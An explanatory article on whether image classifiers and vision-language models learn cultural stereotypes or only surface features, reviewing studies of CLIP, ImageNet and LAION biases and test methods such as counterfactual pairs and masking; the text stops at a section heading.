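# Do image classifiers learn cultural stereotypes or only surface features, and how can we test for it?

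## What separates a stereotype from a surface feature in an image classifier

An image classifier is a computer model that labels pictures, choosing each label either from a fixed list or from words the user supplies. Classifiers learn from large collections of labelled or captioned pictures, and training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that involve people. A classifier may therefore label a picture "basketball" because a Black player is in it, or name the wrong country for a dish because of the landmark behind it.

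Errors like these have two possible explanations. The model may have learned a stereotype, a generalisation that ties a social or national group to an object, activity or trait, and applied it to an individual case. Or it may have learned a surface feature, a visible property of the picture such as colour, texture, clothing or background, and used it regardless of its social meaning.

An image classifier might label a photograph of a man in a sombrero at a street party "Mexican". Even if the label is right, the model could have reached it in several ways. It may have matched the hat's wide brim and tall crown to a word that often came with that shape in training, in which case it would give the same label to a sombrero on a coat stand. It may have a general representation of "Mexican" that many cues can activate, so that a flag or a shop sign would have led to the same label without the hat.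 Or the model may associate the hat with more than a nationality, and would also rate the man as festive, or as an immigrant, if asked.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each point. A classifier passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic to produce a much shorter list of numbers, its representation of the picture. For each possible label, the model has a set of weights, one for each number in the representation. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and returns the label with the highest total. Nothing in this procedure marks one number as "hat" and another as "nationality". If hat brims and the label "Mexican" often occur together in the training data, training will tend to give that label large weights on the numbers that brims raise, because those weights reduce the model's errors.

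Vision-language models relate pictures to text. The best-known early one is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and both map their inputs to the same space. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs and moved each picture's representation closer to that of its own text and further from those of the other texts in the batch.

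To classify a new picture, the user writes a sentence for each possible label, such as "a photo of a Mexican person". The model computes the cosine similarity between the picture's representation v and each sentence's representation t,

s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. It then scales the similarities and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) still gives this recipe as the standard one.

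Converting scores into probabilities makes small differences look large. Suppose the man in the sombrero scores 0.28 for "Mexican", 0.25 for "Spanish" and 0.24 for "Texan" (invented figures). With a scaling factor of 100, the highest that CLIP's training allowed, these become probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. A reader could take 94% for near certainty, although the picture matches "Mexican" only slightly better than the other two descriptions.

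The probabilities also depend on which labels are in the list. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP 10,000 pictures of faces and a list of labels that mixed race and gender categories with words such as "thief", "criminal" and "gorilla". For children aged three to nine, CLIP chose a crime-related or non-human label in 35.0% of cases. Adding the label "child" reduced the share to 4.3%. For people in their twenties, it fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%. Likewise, if the list contains only nationalities, the classifier has to assign one to the man in the sombrero, though "a man in a costume" might have scored higher if it had been included.

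Other vision-language models answer questions about a picture. They convert the picture into units that a language model processes alongside the question to write an answer. That answer can therefore also reflect stereotypes about Mexicans that the language model learned from text.

### When a correlation is spurious

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the roles the hat may play in the classifier's decision. A task maps input features (pixels, or higher-level properties such as the colour of a wing) to a target. The relevant features are those that solve the task in the intended way. A spurious correlation is a correlation between the target and any other feature. It becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it to make its decision.

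On this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The paper's running example is a model that should tell waterbirds from landbirds but relies on the water in the background. The background is spurious if the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to judge it by its habitat. Similarly, the sombrero is the relevant feature for answering "What is this man wearing?" but a spurious one for answering "What nationality is he?"

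Steinmann and colleagues argue that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, so they reject an earlier definition that reserved the term for features that do not predict the target. They separate correlations by origin. Waterbirds appear more often on water in real life, so that correlation is world-induced. If only the photographers of waterbirds had signed their pictures, the correlation between signature and label would be sampling-induced, because it would come from how the data was collected. The sombrero's correlation with Mexico could easily be both, since the hat has real roots there but may appear far more often in captioned web photographs than on Mexican streets.

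The definitions do not mention social groups, however. A photographer's signature, for example, can be a shortcut without being a stereotype. Steinmann and colleagues remark that unwanted social patterns in data differ little, technically, from other spurious correlations. This similarity makes them easier to remove but harder to tell apart. Calling a link a stereotype requires evidence from outside the model that people hold it.

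### Visual and non-visual stereotypes

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) took that evidence from SeeGULL, an existing collection of stereotypes that pairs national groups with attributes. *ViSAGe* studies models that generate pictures, but the problem it had to solve first also applies to classifiers. A picture can show some stereotypes, such as the one linking Mexicans with sombreros, but cannot straightforwardly show others, such as the one linking the Chinese with intelligence.

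Three annotators rated whether an image can depict each of SeeGULL's 1,994 attributes, on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". An attribute counted as visual only if all three agreed or strongly agreed, and 385 did. At least two annotators strongly agreed that an image can depict about a fifth of the attributes, including "elephant" and "dark skin". For nearly three in ten, no two annotators gave the same rating.

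Separating visual from non-visual attributes is useful because a test can check the visual ones against the picture. If a model labels a picture "sombrero", anyone can look to see whether there is one. Nothing in a picture can confirm that a person is intelligent, so if a model applies that label more often to some national groups than to others, the difference is hard to explain as accurate perception. But the visual category also includes "poor", since the guidelines let annotators agree to attributes that a viewer can deduce from visual cues. Deducing poverty from a person's clothes is already a social judgment, whether a viewer or a model does it.

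Jha and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction from a classifier. They asked for a picture of a Mexican person and checked it for sombreros, whereas a classifier uses the sombrero to predict that the person is Mexican. The association can be much stronger in one direction than in the other, because a hat that few members of a group wear may still be rare enough elsewhere to point to that group.

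### Three questions for the tests

The usual way to test whether a model has learned an association is an embedding association test, which measures whether one set of pictures lies closer than another to a given set of words or pictures in the model's representation. If sombreros lie closer to "Mexican" than other wide-brimmed hats do, and the difference is larger than randomly reshuffling the pictures between the two groups would produce, the model has learned the association.

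A stereotype that a classifier has learned may not show in its most probable labels. When Radford and colleagues ran CLIP on portraits of members of the US Congress, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". "Nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men, only after they lowered the probability cut-off from 4% to 0.5%. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found a neuron (a single unit of the network) inside CLIP that responds to both immigration and Latin America. They call such neurons a warning sign but add that having them does not make a network prejudiced.

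To test whether a classifier's label depends on a feature, someone has to change that feature and see whether the label changes. The cleanest way is to use a counterfactual pair, two pictures meant to differ in only one respect, such as a person's skin tone or the country shown in the background. For example, a tester could replace a man's sombrero with a baseball cap and keep his face, the light and the street the same. The label "Mexican" depends on the sombrero if it disappears more often after this swap than after a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one baseball cap with another.

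Two other tools work on the original picture. A heatmap highlights the parts of the picture that, according to an explanation method, contributed to the model's answer. A bright patch on the hat makes it plausible that the answer depends on the hat, but doesn't show whether the model used it as a shape or as a sign of nationality. A concept activation vector is a direction in the model's representation that separates pictures showing a chosen concept from other pictures. If a small step in the "sombrero" direction raises the score for "Mexican", the score is sensitive to the sombrero concept.

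**Does the association depend on one particular cue, or on a representation of the group that new cues also trigger?** If it depends on one cue, that cue will have its effect anywhere in the image. One can test this by adding a distractor, something that should not change the correct answer about the target object. For example, one can place the sombrero on the wall behind a bareheaded man and check whether the classifier now labels him Mexican. If it does, and the flag and the shop sign have no such effect, the association is probably only with the hat's shape.

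Showing that a classifier represents a group requires cues that look nothing alike. These cues should all activate the same part of the model, and disabling that part should weaken answers that depend on any of them. CLIP meets the first condition for many places. The region neurons described in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* respond to country names, architecture, distinctive clothing and the faces of the region's most common ethnicity, and many also respond to the right location on an unlabelled map.

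There is evidence for the second condition from newer models that answer questions. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) switched off the 1% of neurons most specific to a culture in the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.5 percentage points on questions about that culture and 0.6 points on questions about other cultures. In LLaVA-v1.6, an older model, the difference was much smaller, with drops of 1.4 and 0.6 points. The questions tested cultural knowledge, such as the name of an Indian sweet. A model needs that knowledge to answer correctly, so meeting this condition shows that the model represents the group but leaves open whether the representation leads to anything unfair.

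### How both answers can be true

A model that relies on a surface feature, such as the hat's shape, may still be stereotyping. *Algorithmic Bias* (Johnson, 2020) illustrates this with a simple program that decides whether people are good with computers. For each new person, the program finds the five people closest in age in its training data and assigns the label most of them have. If the older people in the data are mostly bad with computers, the program will label a new older person the same way, even though its code only calculates distances and contains no rule about older people.

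The program also doesn't need to know anyone's age. If it instead uses how much a person trusts Fox News, whose viewers are mostly older, the results will be similar. Johnson calls such a stand-in a proxy, and calls a bias that the system doesn't represent anywhere "truly implicit". By the same reasoning, a classifier with no representation of Mexicans, only a weight linking wide brims to "poor", would still apply the stereotype to people in sombreros through that surface feature.

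Models that describe people can infer an occupation from clothing with or without relying on a stereotype. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports models that took a person in a turban for a farmer and linked a hijab to caregiving work. It also reports a model that correctly recognised a police officer because a red hat was part of the uniform. The uniform is evidence of the job because officers wear it to work, whereas the turban is evidence of a group, and the model infers the occupation by generalising about that group.

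A cue that was purely a surface feature should also have much the same effect on any face. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius et al., 2026) generated 500 faces, changed one visual detail at a time, and asked six models to choose between pairs of descriptions such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". Long hair lowered the share of favourable choices by about two percentage points on men's faces and raised it by about half a point on women's. These shifts are small, and the training data may simply have included fewer long-haired men, but a response to hair alone would not change direction with the gender of the face.

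A classifier can also be accurate and still rely on a stereotype. Suppose that 80 of every 100 photographs of a person in a sombrero show a Mexican (the figure is invented). A model that always answers "Mexican" for these photographs will be right 80 times and wrong about the other 20 people because of their hats. Better data collection will not necessarily help. Johnson notes that even carefully gathered data can reflect a social pattern that may itself result from discrimination. Discouraging the model from using the hat as a proxy can then make it less accurate, since the hat was its best clue to the nationality of most people in the pictures.

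## How a classifier comes to link objects with groups of people

A new classifier starts with random weights, so its first labels are arbitrary. During training, a program runs labelled pictures through it, measures how far the probability of each correct label falls below 1, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Because the weights change in all layers, training determines both which properties of a picture the classifier represents and how much each one affects the label.

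For the final layer, the rule fits on one line. Let r be one number in the representation, say one that is high when the picture shows dark skin. Let y be 1 for a basketball picture and 0 for any other, and let p be the probability that the model gave to "basketball". The weight between that number and the label changes by

Δw = η (y − p) r,

where η is a small constant that sets the size of the step. Every basketball picture with a dark-skinned person pushes the weight up, because y − p is positive. Every other picture with such a person pushes it down, because y is 0. If dark-skinned people were equally common in all classes, the pushes would roughly cancel, however many of them appeared in the basketball pictures.

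What a cue is worth therefore depends on a comparison between classes:

odds with the cue = odds before × (share of basketball pictures with the cue ÷ share of other pictures with it).

If, for example, a whistle appeared in 2% of basketball pictures and 0.1% of other pictures, seeing one would multiply the odds that a picture shows basketball by 20. Human faces appear in far more basketball pictures than whistles do, but they do little to help distinguish basketball from volleyball.

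### The basketball pictures

ImageNet is a collection of web pictures sorted under English nouns, and "basketball" is one of the 1,000 classes in its most widely used version. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) examined which basketball pictures a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet (ResNet-101) treats as most typical.

They ranked the pictures by how well the label withstood adversarial steps. Each step changes the pixels by an amount too small for a person to notice, in the direction that raises the network's error:

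x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y)),

where x is the picture, y its correct label, ℓ the error and ε the size of the change. A picture that kept its label after ten steps counted as typical, and one that lost it after the first step as atypical. Few pictures last ten steps: in another experiment in the paper, on 20 classes, such an attack cut the network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%.

Examples chosen by the ranking also help people recognize a class, though only slightly. Workers matched a new picture to one of six classes, each represented by six examples. They were correct 57% of the time when the ranking was used to choose typical and atypical examples, and 50% of the time when the examples were random.

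For basketball, Stock and Cisse counted the pictures with at least one white or one Black person. A picture can count towards both.

| Basketball pictures | At least one white person | At least one Black person |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 55% | 53% |
| Most typical | 44% | 78% |
| Least typical | 90% | 20% |

The paper describes the typical and atypical pictures only as a "reduced subset" and gives no count. The percentages would fit samples as small as nine typical pictures (seven of nine is 78%, four of nine is 44%) and ten atypical ones. Even with samples that small, a difference this large in the share of pictures with a Black person would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But that figure assumes that nobody picked the pictures with the players in mind, and the paper doesn't explain how the pictures were selected.

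Stock and Cisse also searched the internet for pairs of similar photographs in which the main visible difference was skin colour. The network labelled all the pictures of Black people "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels. These come close to counterfactual pairs, but they are separate photographs, so pose, light and clothing may differ too. When Stock and Cisse ranked the patches of one correctly labelled basketball picture by importance, the top patches showed the player's jersey as well as his skin.

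The paper ends with two more errors, for which it gives no figures. The network very often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball", a link that other researchers later tested with concept activation vectors. It also often labelled street lamps against a blue sky as "traffic light", an error that involves no social group.

### Is frequency enough to explain it?

Stock and Cisse say the cause is unclear, but they suggest that Black people may be more common in basketball pictures than in pictures from the other 999 classes. A calculation can show whether that difference would be enough to explain the link.

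Suppose that Black people appear in 5% of the other pictures and white people in 20%. Both figures are invented, while the shares within the basketball class are the measured ones. The ratios are then

53 ÷ 5 = 10.6 for a Black person, and 55 ÷ 20 = 2.75 for a white person.

Now take a picture whose floor, lighting and ball have already brought the odds of "basketball" to even. A Black player raises the probability to about 91%, a white player to about 73%. (Multiplying the odds like this treats the cues as independent, which in real photographs they seldom are.)

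The size of the effect depends on the invented figures, but its direction hardly does. The two groups are almost equally common within the class, so those shares nearly cancel, and the Black player is the stronger cue as long as white people are at least 4% more common than Black people in the other classes. The size also depends on the rest of the picture, because the cue is weak by itself. Among 1,000 equally common classes, a ratio of 10.6 raises the probability of "basketball" from 0.1% to only about 1%. The hypothesis can explain why a classifier would apply that label to a picture that already resembles basketball, but not to a portrait in an office.

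In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) had workers record the skin colour of people in 100 pictures from each of 139 ImageNet categories of people. On average, 6.2% of the pictures in a category showed someone with dark skin. For "basketball player" the figure was 34.5%, or 5.6 times the average. The 1,000-class version of ImageNet consists mostly of objects and animals, and many of its pictures show no people, so the average is probably lower there and the ratio higher.

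Frequency could therefore produce the link, and the data tend to fit that explanation. But if the Black players in the training pictures are more often professionals in team jerseys under arena lights, and the white players are more often children in a driveway, the network could have ranked the pictures by jersey and lighting and produced the same counts of people. The web pairs are evidence against this alternative to the extent that the clothes in them matched.

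### The people and countries in the pictures

ImageNet's builders searched for nouns on image search engines, in English and four other languages, and paid workers to confirm that each picture matched its noun. Yang and colleagues point out that both steps can skew a class. Search results exaggerate the gender ratios of occupations, and workers confirm a picture more readily when it fits a stereotype. Pictures of one person can also skew a class. For example, 52% of the pictures under "first lady" showed someone with dark skin, because most of them were of Michelle Obama.

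An earlier audit, *Auditing ImageNet* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2019), used automatic face analysis on the 1,000-class version. It classed 42% of faces as female and fewer than 2% as over 60. Pictures of a given object or animal also tended to show people of one sex. For example, 92% of the faces in pictures of the tench, a fish, were classed as male. In a separate test, the gender model was right for only 69% of darker-skinned women, so the female share is uncertain. Dulhanty and Wong did not label race, so their audit cannot supply the missing figure for the basketball hypothesis.

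Countries are even less evenly represented. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) traced the origin of part of ImageNet. About 45% of those pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. The researchers also asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet was likely to label these grooms "chain mail", a kind of armour.

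Classifiers have labelled Indian grooms as armour, though no familiar stereotype links the two. The obvious explanation is a surface feature of the clothes, since heavy embroidery may look more like metal rings than like the suits that probably fill an American "bridegroom" class. But Shankar and colleagues made heatmaps for some of these errors, and every one highlighted the groom's face, not his clothes. Either the heatmaps were misleading or the faces contributed to the error.

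Household objects show a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial, on Dollar Street, a set of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each family's income. Human judges counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five labels was right. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and about 15 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. All six systems mistook a photograph of soap from Nepal for food.

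DeVries and colleagues trace the gap partly to objects that look different and partly to objects in unexpected places, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. Such a toothbrush may look ordinary, but the classifier misses it because it relied on the sink and tiles that usually surround one.

The gap has not closed since. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, measured differences of 29 to 33 points between income groups on Dollar Street. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2019 gap, because the 2025 study counted only the top label and used a different selection of pictures. The newest measurement, on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures, is in *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a score for predicting how well a model will handle unfamiliar data. Models with better scores were more accurate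 for all income groups, but the improvement was larger for richer homes.

The labels may explain some of this gap. Dollar Street names many objects by their use, so a straw mat can be labeled "bed". A model that answers "straw mat" is then marked wrong, even though it identified the object correctly. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels the pictures to separate an object's use from what it is.

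A wrong label can also look like a stereotype when there isn't enough evidence that it is one. The Princeton Visual AI Lab reports that a model tested on GeoDE, a set of photographs of everyday objects from different world regions, often labelled a house "religious building". The lab calls this a stereotype, but the model could equally have been responding to domes, arches or white plaster.

### What captions add

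Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. A classifier trained on these classes can link Black people to basketball but not to crime, because it has no label for crime. Vision-language models such as CLIP instead learn from captions, which contain nationalities, occupations and insults.

When a model is trained on captions instead of classes, a cue matters if it appears with some words more often than with others. A caption also applies to the whole picture, so if it mentions a crime, training links those words to whoever is visible, even if that person is the victim or the detective.

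*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured what such captions contain in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Automatic models found about 200 million people in the collection and labelled each one's perceived gender and race. More than half received no race label because the picture didn't show enough to judge. Of the rest, white people were the largest group, about four times as numerous as Black people, the next largest.

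Among pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole collection. The share perceived as Black was 51% higher, and the share perceived as white was 22% lower. The race labels are rough. They matched human annotators' labels only moderately well, though almost as well as the annotators' labels matched each other.

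To find the topics most closely tied to each group, Girrbach and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between a group i and a topic t,

PMI(i, t) = log [ P(i, t) / (P(i) P(t)) ],

which is positive when the two occur together more often than they would by chance. This is much the same comparison as in the basketball calculation, on a logarithmic scale. For Black men, "basketball" was among the top topics. For Middle Eastern men, the list included firearms and the military. However, the topics came from descriptions that another vision-language model had written for each person. If that model already associates Black men with basketball, some of its own associations will have entered the result.

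Their most direct evidence concerns gender. For each of more than two thousand words for social roles, such as "sailor", they counted how often pictures captioned with the word showed women and how often they showed men. They then measured how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men inside CLIP models trained on the same collection. Depending on the test pictures, the counts predicted between 57% and 71% of the variation in this gender association in one of the models. The result for race was inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not white.

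Captions also name countries. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify the country named in captions about 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags, in three large collections. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. More than half of the captions named no place, and the place a caption names may not be where the picture was taken.

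What a model can learn about a country depends on how varied its pictures and captions are, as well as how many there are. Norway appears more often than Mexico in the largest of the three collections, but its pictures are more alike, showing mostly mountains, scenic views and bridges. The captions for Mexico cover a wider range of themes, including police and migrants. A model trained on these captions could learn to link a man in a sombrero with immigration, even if no caption connected the two, because both would occur near the word "Mexico".

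### Whether more data helps

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a larger training collection dilutes such links. It compared open versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M or on LAION-2B, which has about two billion pairs. The test pictures were 597 portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. All wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression, so clothing could not explain any difference. For each portrait, the models chose between "human being" and seven labels that Radford and colleagues had used: "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

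The table gives the share of men's faces labelled "criminal" by a smaller model (ViT-B-32) and a larger one (ViT-L-14).

| Men | Smaller model, 400M | Smaller model, 2B | Larger model, 400M | Larger model, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

More data lowered the rate in the smaller model and raised it steeply in the larger one. Black men received the label most often in all four cases.

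The rise in the larger model is not straightforward. For Black men, the increase in "criminal" labels was about as large as the decrease in "suspicious person" labels, and the share labeled "human being" barely changed. Most of those faces had a degrading label before and after. For white women, by contrast, the share labeled "human being" fell by 56 points. Birhane and colleagues warn that a different choice of labels or wording could easily reverse the results. The two collections also differ in more than size, because the makers of the larger one accepted looser matches between pictures and captions.

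Wang and colleagues drew random samples of one and ten billion image-text pairs from a collection of 100 billion, then trained models on each sample and on the whole collection, using the same amount of computing. Going from ten to 100 billion pairs did not weaken the links between gender and occupation, such as matching a picture of a woman to "secretary" rather than "manager". The models also still labelled random ImageNet pictures "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time.

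The comparison between classes predicts this, because a random sample ten times as large has the same proportions, so a cue that was three times as common with one word as with another still is. The larger sample does add more examples of rare things. In one model, accuracy at guessing where a Dollar Street picture came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Wang and colleagues count this as a gain in cultural diversity, and it may be one for recognising unfamiliar objects. It also means that the representation separates countries better, which is necessary for a model to apply a national stereotype.

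Wang and colleagues also report that the larger collection narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups, but their figures support this only weakly. When the collection grew from ten billion to 100 billion pairs, the income gap on Dollar Street shrank by about one point in two models and grew slightly in the third. The regional gap on GeoDE shrank in all three, but it was at most 5.5 points to begin with.

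Larger models are not a more dependable remedy. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 vision-language models on two tasks with misleading cues. In one, the model had to recognise blond hair in a set of portraits where few blond people are men. In the other, it had to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, could suggest the wrong answer. Each model's score was its accuracy on the group of pictures where it did worst.

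Larger models tended to do better on the hair colour task (a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by size and by score gave the same order). On the task with two misleading cues, the correlation fell to 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, but the amount of training data still helped predict scores, with a correlation of 0.41. Both tasks measure reliance on shortcuts in general, and neither involves nationality or race.

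The choice of data mattered more than either kind of size. On the car task, models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% on their worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, though the models also differed in design. Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, similarly found that the training collection was the best predictor of how strong social associations were across 131 CLIP models, while network design made little difference.

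However, filtering also has a drawback. The usual method keeps the pairs whose picture and caption match well according to an existing CLIP model. When Wang and colleagues filtered their collection this way, the resulting model did better on standard Western tests but worse on pictures from other cultures. Such a filter tends to discard pictures that the older model did not recognise, so it would probably discard a picture of an Indian groom that the model mistook for a suit of armour.

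## Which cues are enough: blurring, masking and cropping the image

Training strengthens any cue that is more common in one class than in the others, so a classifier may be able to predict the same label from several different cues. Testers can find out which cues could support a label by removing information from the pictures in steps and measuring accuracy after each step. They can blur the pictures, paint over the people, paint over everything except the people, or shrink each picture to one pixel of its average colour. If a classifier still does better than chance, the remaining information is enough to predict the label with that accuracy.

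The tester can run the original model on the altered pictures or train a new model on them. Running the original tests the model in question directly, but its accuracy may drop either because it needed the missing cue or because it was not trained on photographs with a black box in the middle. Training a new model on the altered pictures avoids the second problem, but the new model's accuracy shows what information the pictures contain, which the original model may not have used.

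A tester can use a pretrained network to turn each altered picture into a representation, then train only a final set of weights on those representations. This makes the test practical even for vision-language models trained on billions of pictures.

In a companion test, the tester predicts the label using only a few named cues, such as "wears glasses" or "holds a handbag". If these predictions are as accurate as the classifier's predictions from the whole image, the classifier's accuracy is no evidence that it found anything beyond those cues.

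The studies below measure success by the area under the curve, or AUC. Take one random picture a from the first class and one random picture b from the second, and let s be the score that the model gives for the first class. Then

AUC = P( s(a) > s(b) ),

the probability that the model ranks the two correctly. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect model 100%.

### Telling women from men without seeing them

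Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, applied the test to two image collections widely used in vision research, COCO and OpenImages. COCO (Common Objects in Context) contains everyday scenes with the people and objects outlined by annotators. The gender labels, taken from captions for COCO and from annotators for OpenImages, record how people looked to others. For each alteration, the researchers trained and tested a separate copy of a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet.

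| What the COCO pictures still showed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6% |
| The person's white silhouette on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| 17 points marking the person's pose | 64.8% |
| A white rectangle on black where the person was | 58.0% |
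| The average colour of the whole picture | 58.0% |

The last row uses only three numbers per picture, the average amounts of red, green and blue. Meister and colleagues suggest that these work because many of the men stand on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up and tend to have lighter skin. The plain rectangle works because women fill more of the picture, 18% on average compared with 13% for men.

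Shrinking the pictures in steps separated the effect of colour from that of shape. At 28 by 28 pixels, the network reached 61.9% on colour pictures and 51.9%, almost chance, on grey ones, so nearly all the useful information left was colour.

The two background rows slightly overstate what the surroundings contribute, because a filled-in outline still shows the person's silhouette, and a rectangle still shows how large the person was and where they stood. A list of the objects in the image avoids this problem because it contains no pixels. A simple model given only the presence or absence of each of COCO's 80 kinds of object reached 75.4%. Skateboards, snowboards and ties predicted men, and handbags, hair driers and teddy bears predicted women. A tie is clothing, so even this list isn't purely about the surroundings. The 14 most gendered objects alone gave 72.1%, and 30 objects picked at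 random gave 66.8%.

In OpenImages, the background with a rectangle over the person gave 63.1%, and the average colour gave 59.1%. The cues also carried over from COCO to OpenImages, where a network trained on COCO backgrounds with the person covered reached 60.7%. However, both collections draw on the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they may share patterns from that site.

Meister and colleagues call all these cues "gender artifacts" because many of them may have nothing to do with how people express gender and may instead result from how the pictures were collected. A gender prediction could really be based on who usually holds an umbrella, or who usually runs. The researchers do not claim that any particular cue causes harm, or that a model trained for another task would pick it up.

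They also examined a method that tries to make a classifier fair by erasing gender from its pictures. A second network learns which pixels reveal gender and removes them. In COCO pictures, 76.8% of the removed pixels lay in the background, which the researchers take as a sign that such methods destroy information the classifier needs for recognising objects. But if people fill about 15% of a typical picture, as the averages above suggest, the method still removed a larger share of the pixels showing people than of the background pixels.

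The table mainly shows the limits of accuracy as a test for stereotypes. A model that labels a snowboarder "male" may be using his face, his stance, the board or the white of the snow, and any of these cues could make it right more often than chance.

### Sexual orientation from photographs of faces

The best-known dispute over this kind of evidence began in 2017, when Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski released a study that the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published the following year. They used 35,326 photographs of white Americans from a dating site and inferred each person's sexual orientation from the gender of the partners they sought. A face recognition network called VGG-Face, which other researchers had built to identify celebrities, turned each cropped face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski compressed these to 500 and trained a simple model to predict whether each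 person was gay or straight.

The AUC was 81% for men and 71% for women with one photograph per person, and rose to 91% and 83% with five. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women on single photographs.

These scores come from pairs of one gay and one straight person, so they are a poor guide to how well the model would do in the general population. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 men are gay and a classifier labels 80% of the men in each group correctly. It will flag 4 of the 5 gay men as gay, but also 19 of the 95 straight men, so most of the men it flags will be straight. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues raised this objection in 2018.

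Wang and Kosinski reported that gay men tended to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and that lesbians differed from straight women in the opposite direction. They linked these differences to a theory that hormone levels before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial development. To support this, they trained a second model on distances between facial landmarks instead of pixels. It reached 85% for men and 70% for women with five photographs, and the outline of the face alone gave 75% and 63%. Since people can't easily groom the outline of their face, Wang and Kosinski considered grooming an unlikely explanation. They accepted that the main classifier also used temporary features such as hairstyle or make-up.

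Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, both Google researchers, and Todorov, a Princeton psychologist, replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018). They started from the composite faces that Wang and Kosinski had published. In these composites, the average straight woman appeared to wear eyeshadow, unlike the average lesbian. Glasses were clearly visible on the gay man and less so on the lesbian, and the straight man had a darker beard and darker skin than the gay man.

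To check whether such habits differ in general, they asked 8,000 Americans on a crowdsourcing site 77 yes/no questions. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache than men attracted to men, and 75% more likely among those under 31. They were also 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could explain the darker skin without involving hormones. Gay men in their forties had as much facial hair as straight men of that age, which fashion explains better than biology.

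Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then used the answers to build a named-cue baseline. Given a pair of women, one straight and one lesbian, the rule guesses that the one wearing eyeshadow is straight if only one of them wears it, and otherwise guesses at random. This rule is right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised accuracy to 70% (±3 points), compared with the network's 71% from a photograph. A rule based on height, which is a difference in the body rather than in presentation, was right 51% of the time.

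Another proposed explanation for the landmark model's results is camera angle. A camera held low makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and a camera held high does the reverse. If straight men tend to take selfies from below and straight women from above, the landmarks will differ between the groups even if skull shape does not.

The baseline is limited because the respondents were not the people in the photographs, and the answer to a question such as "Do you work outdoors?" is at best loosely visible in a face. The essay also gives no baseline score for men, on whom the network did best. It does show that the network's 71% score for women is not evidence of a hidden biological signal, because ordinary choices about appearance carry about as much information.

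### The same test on faces

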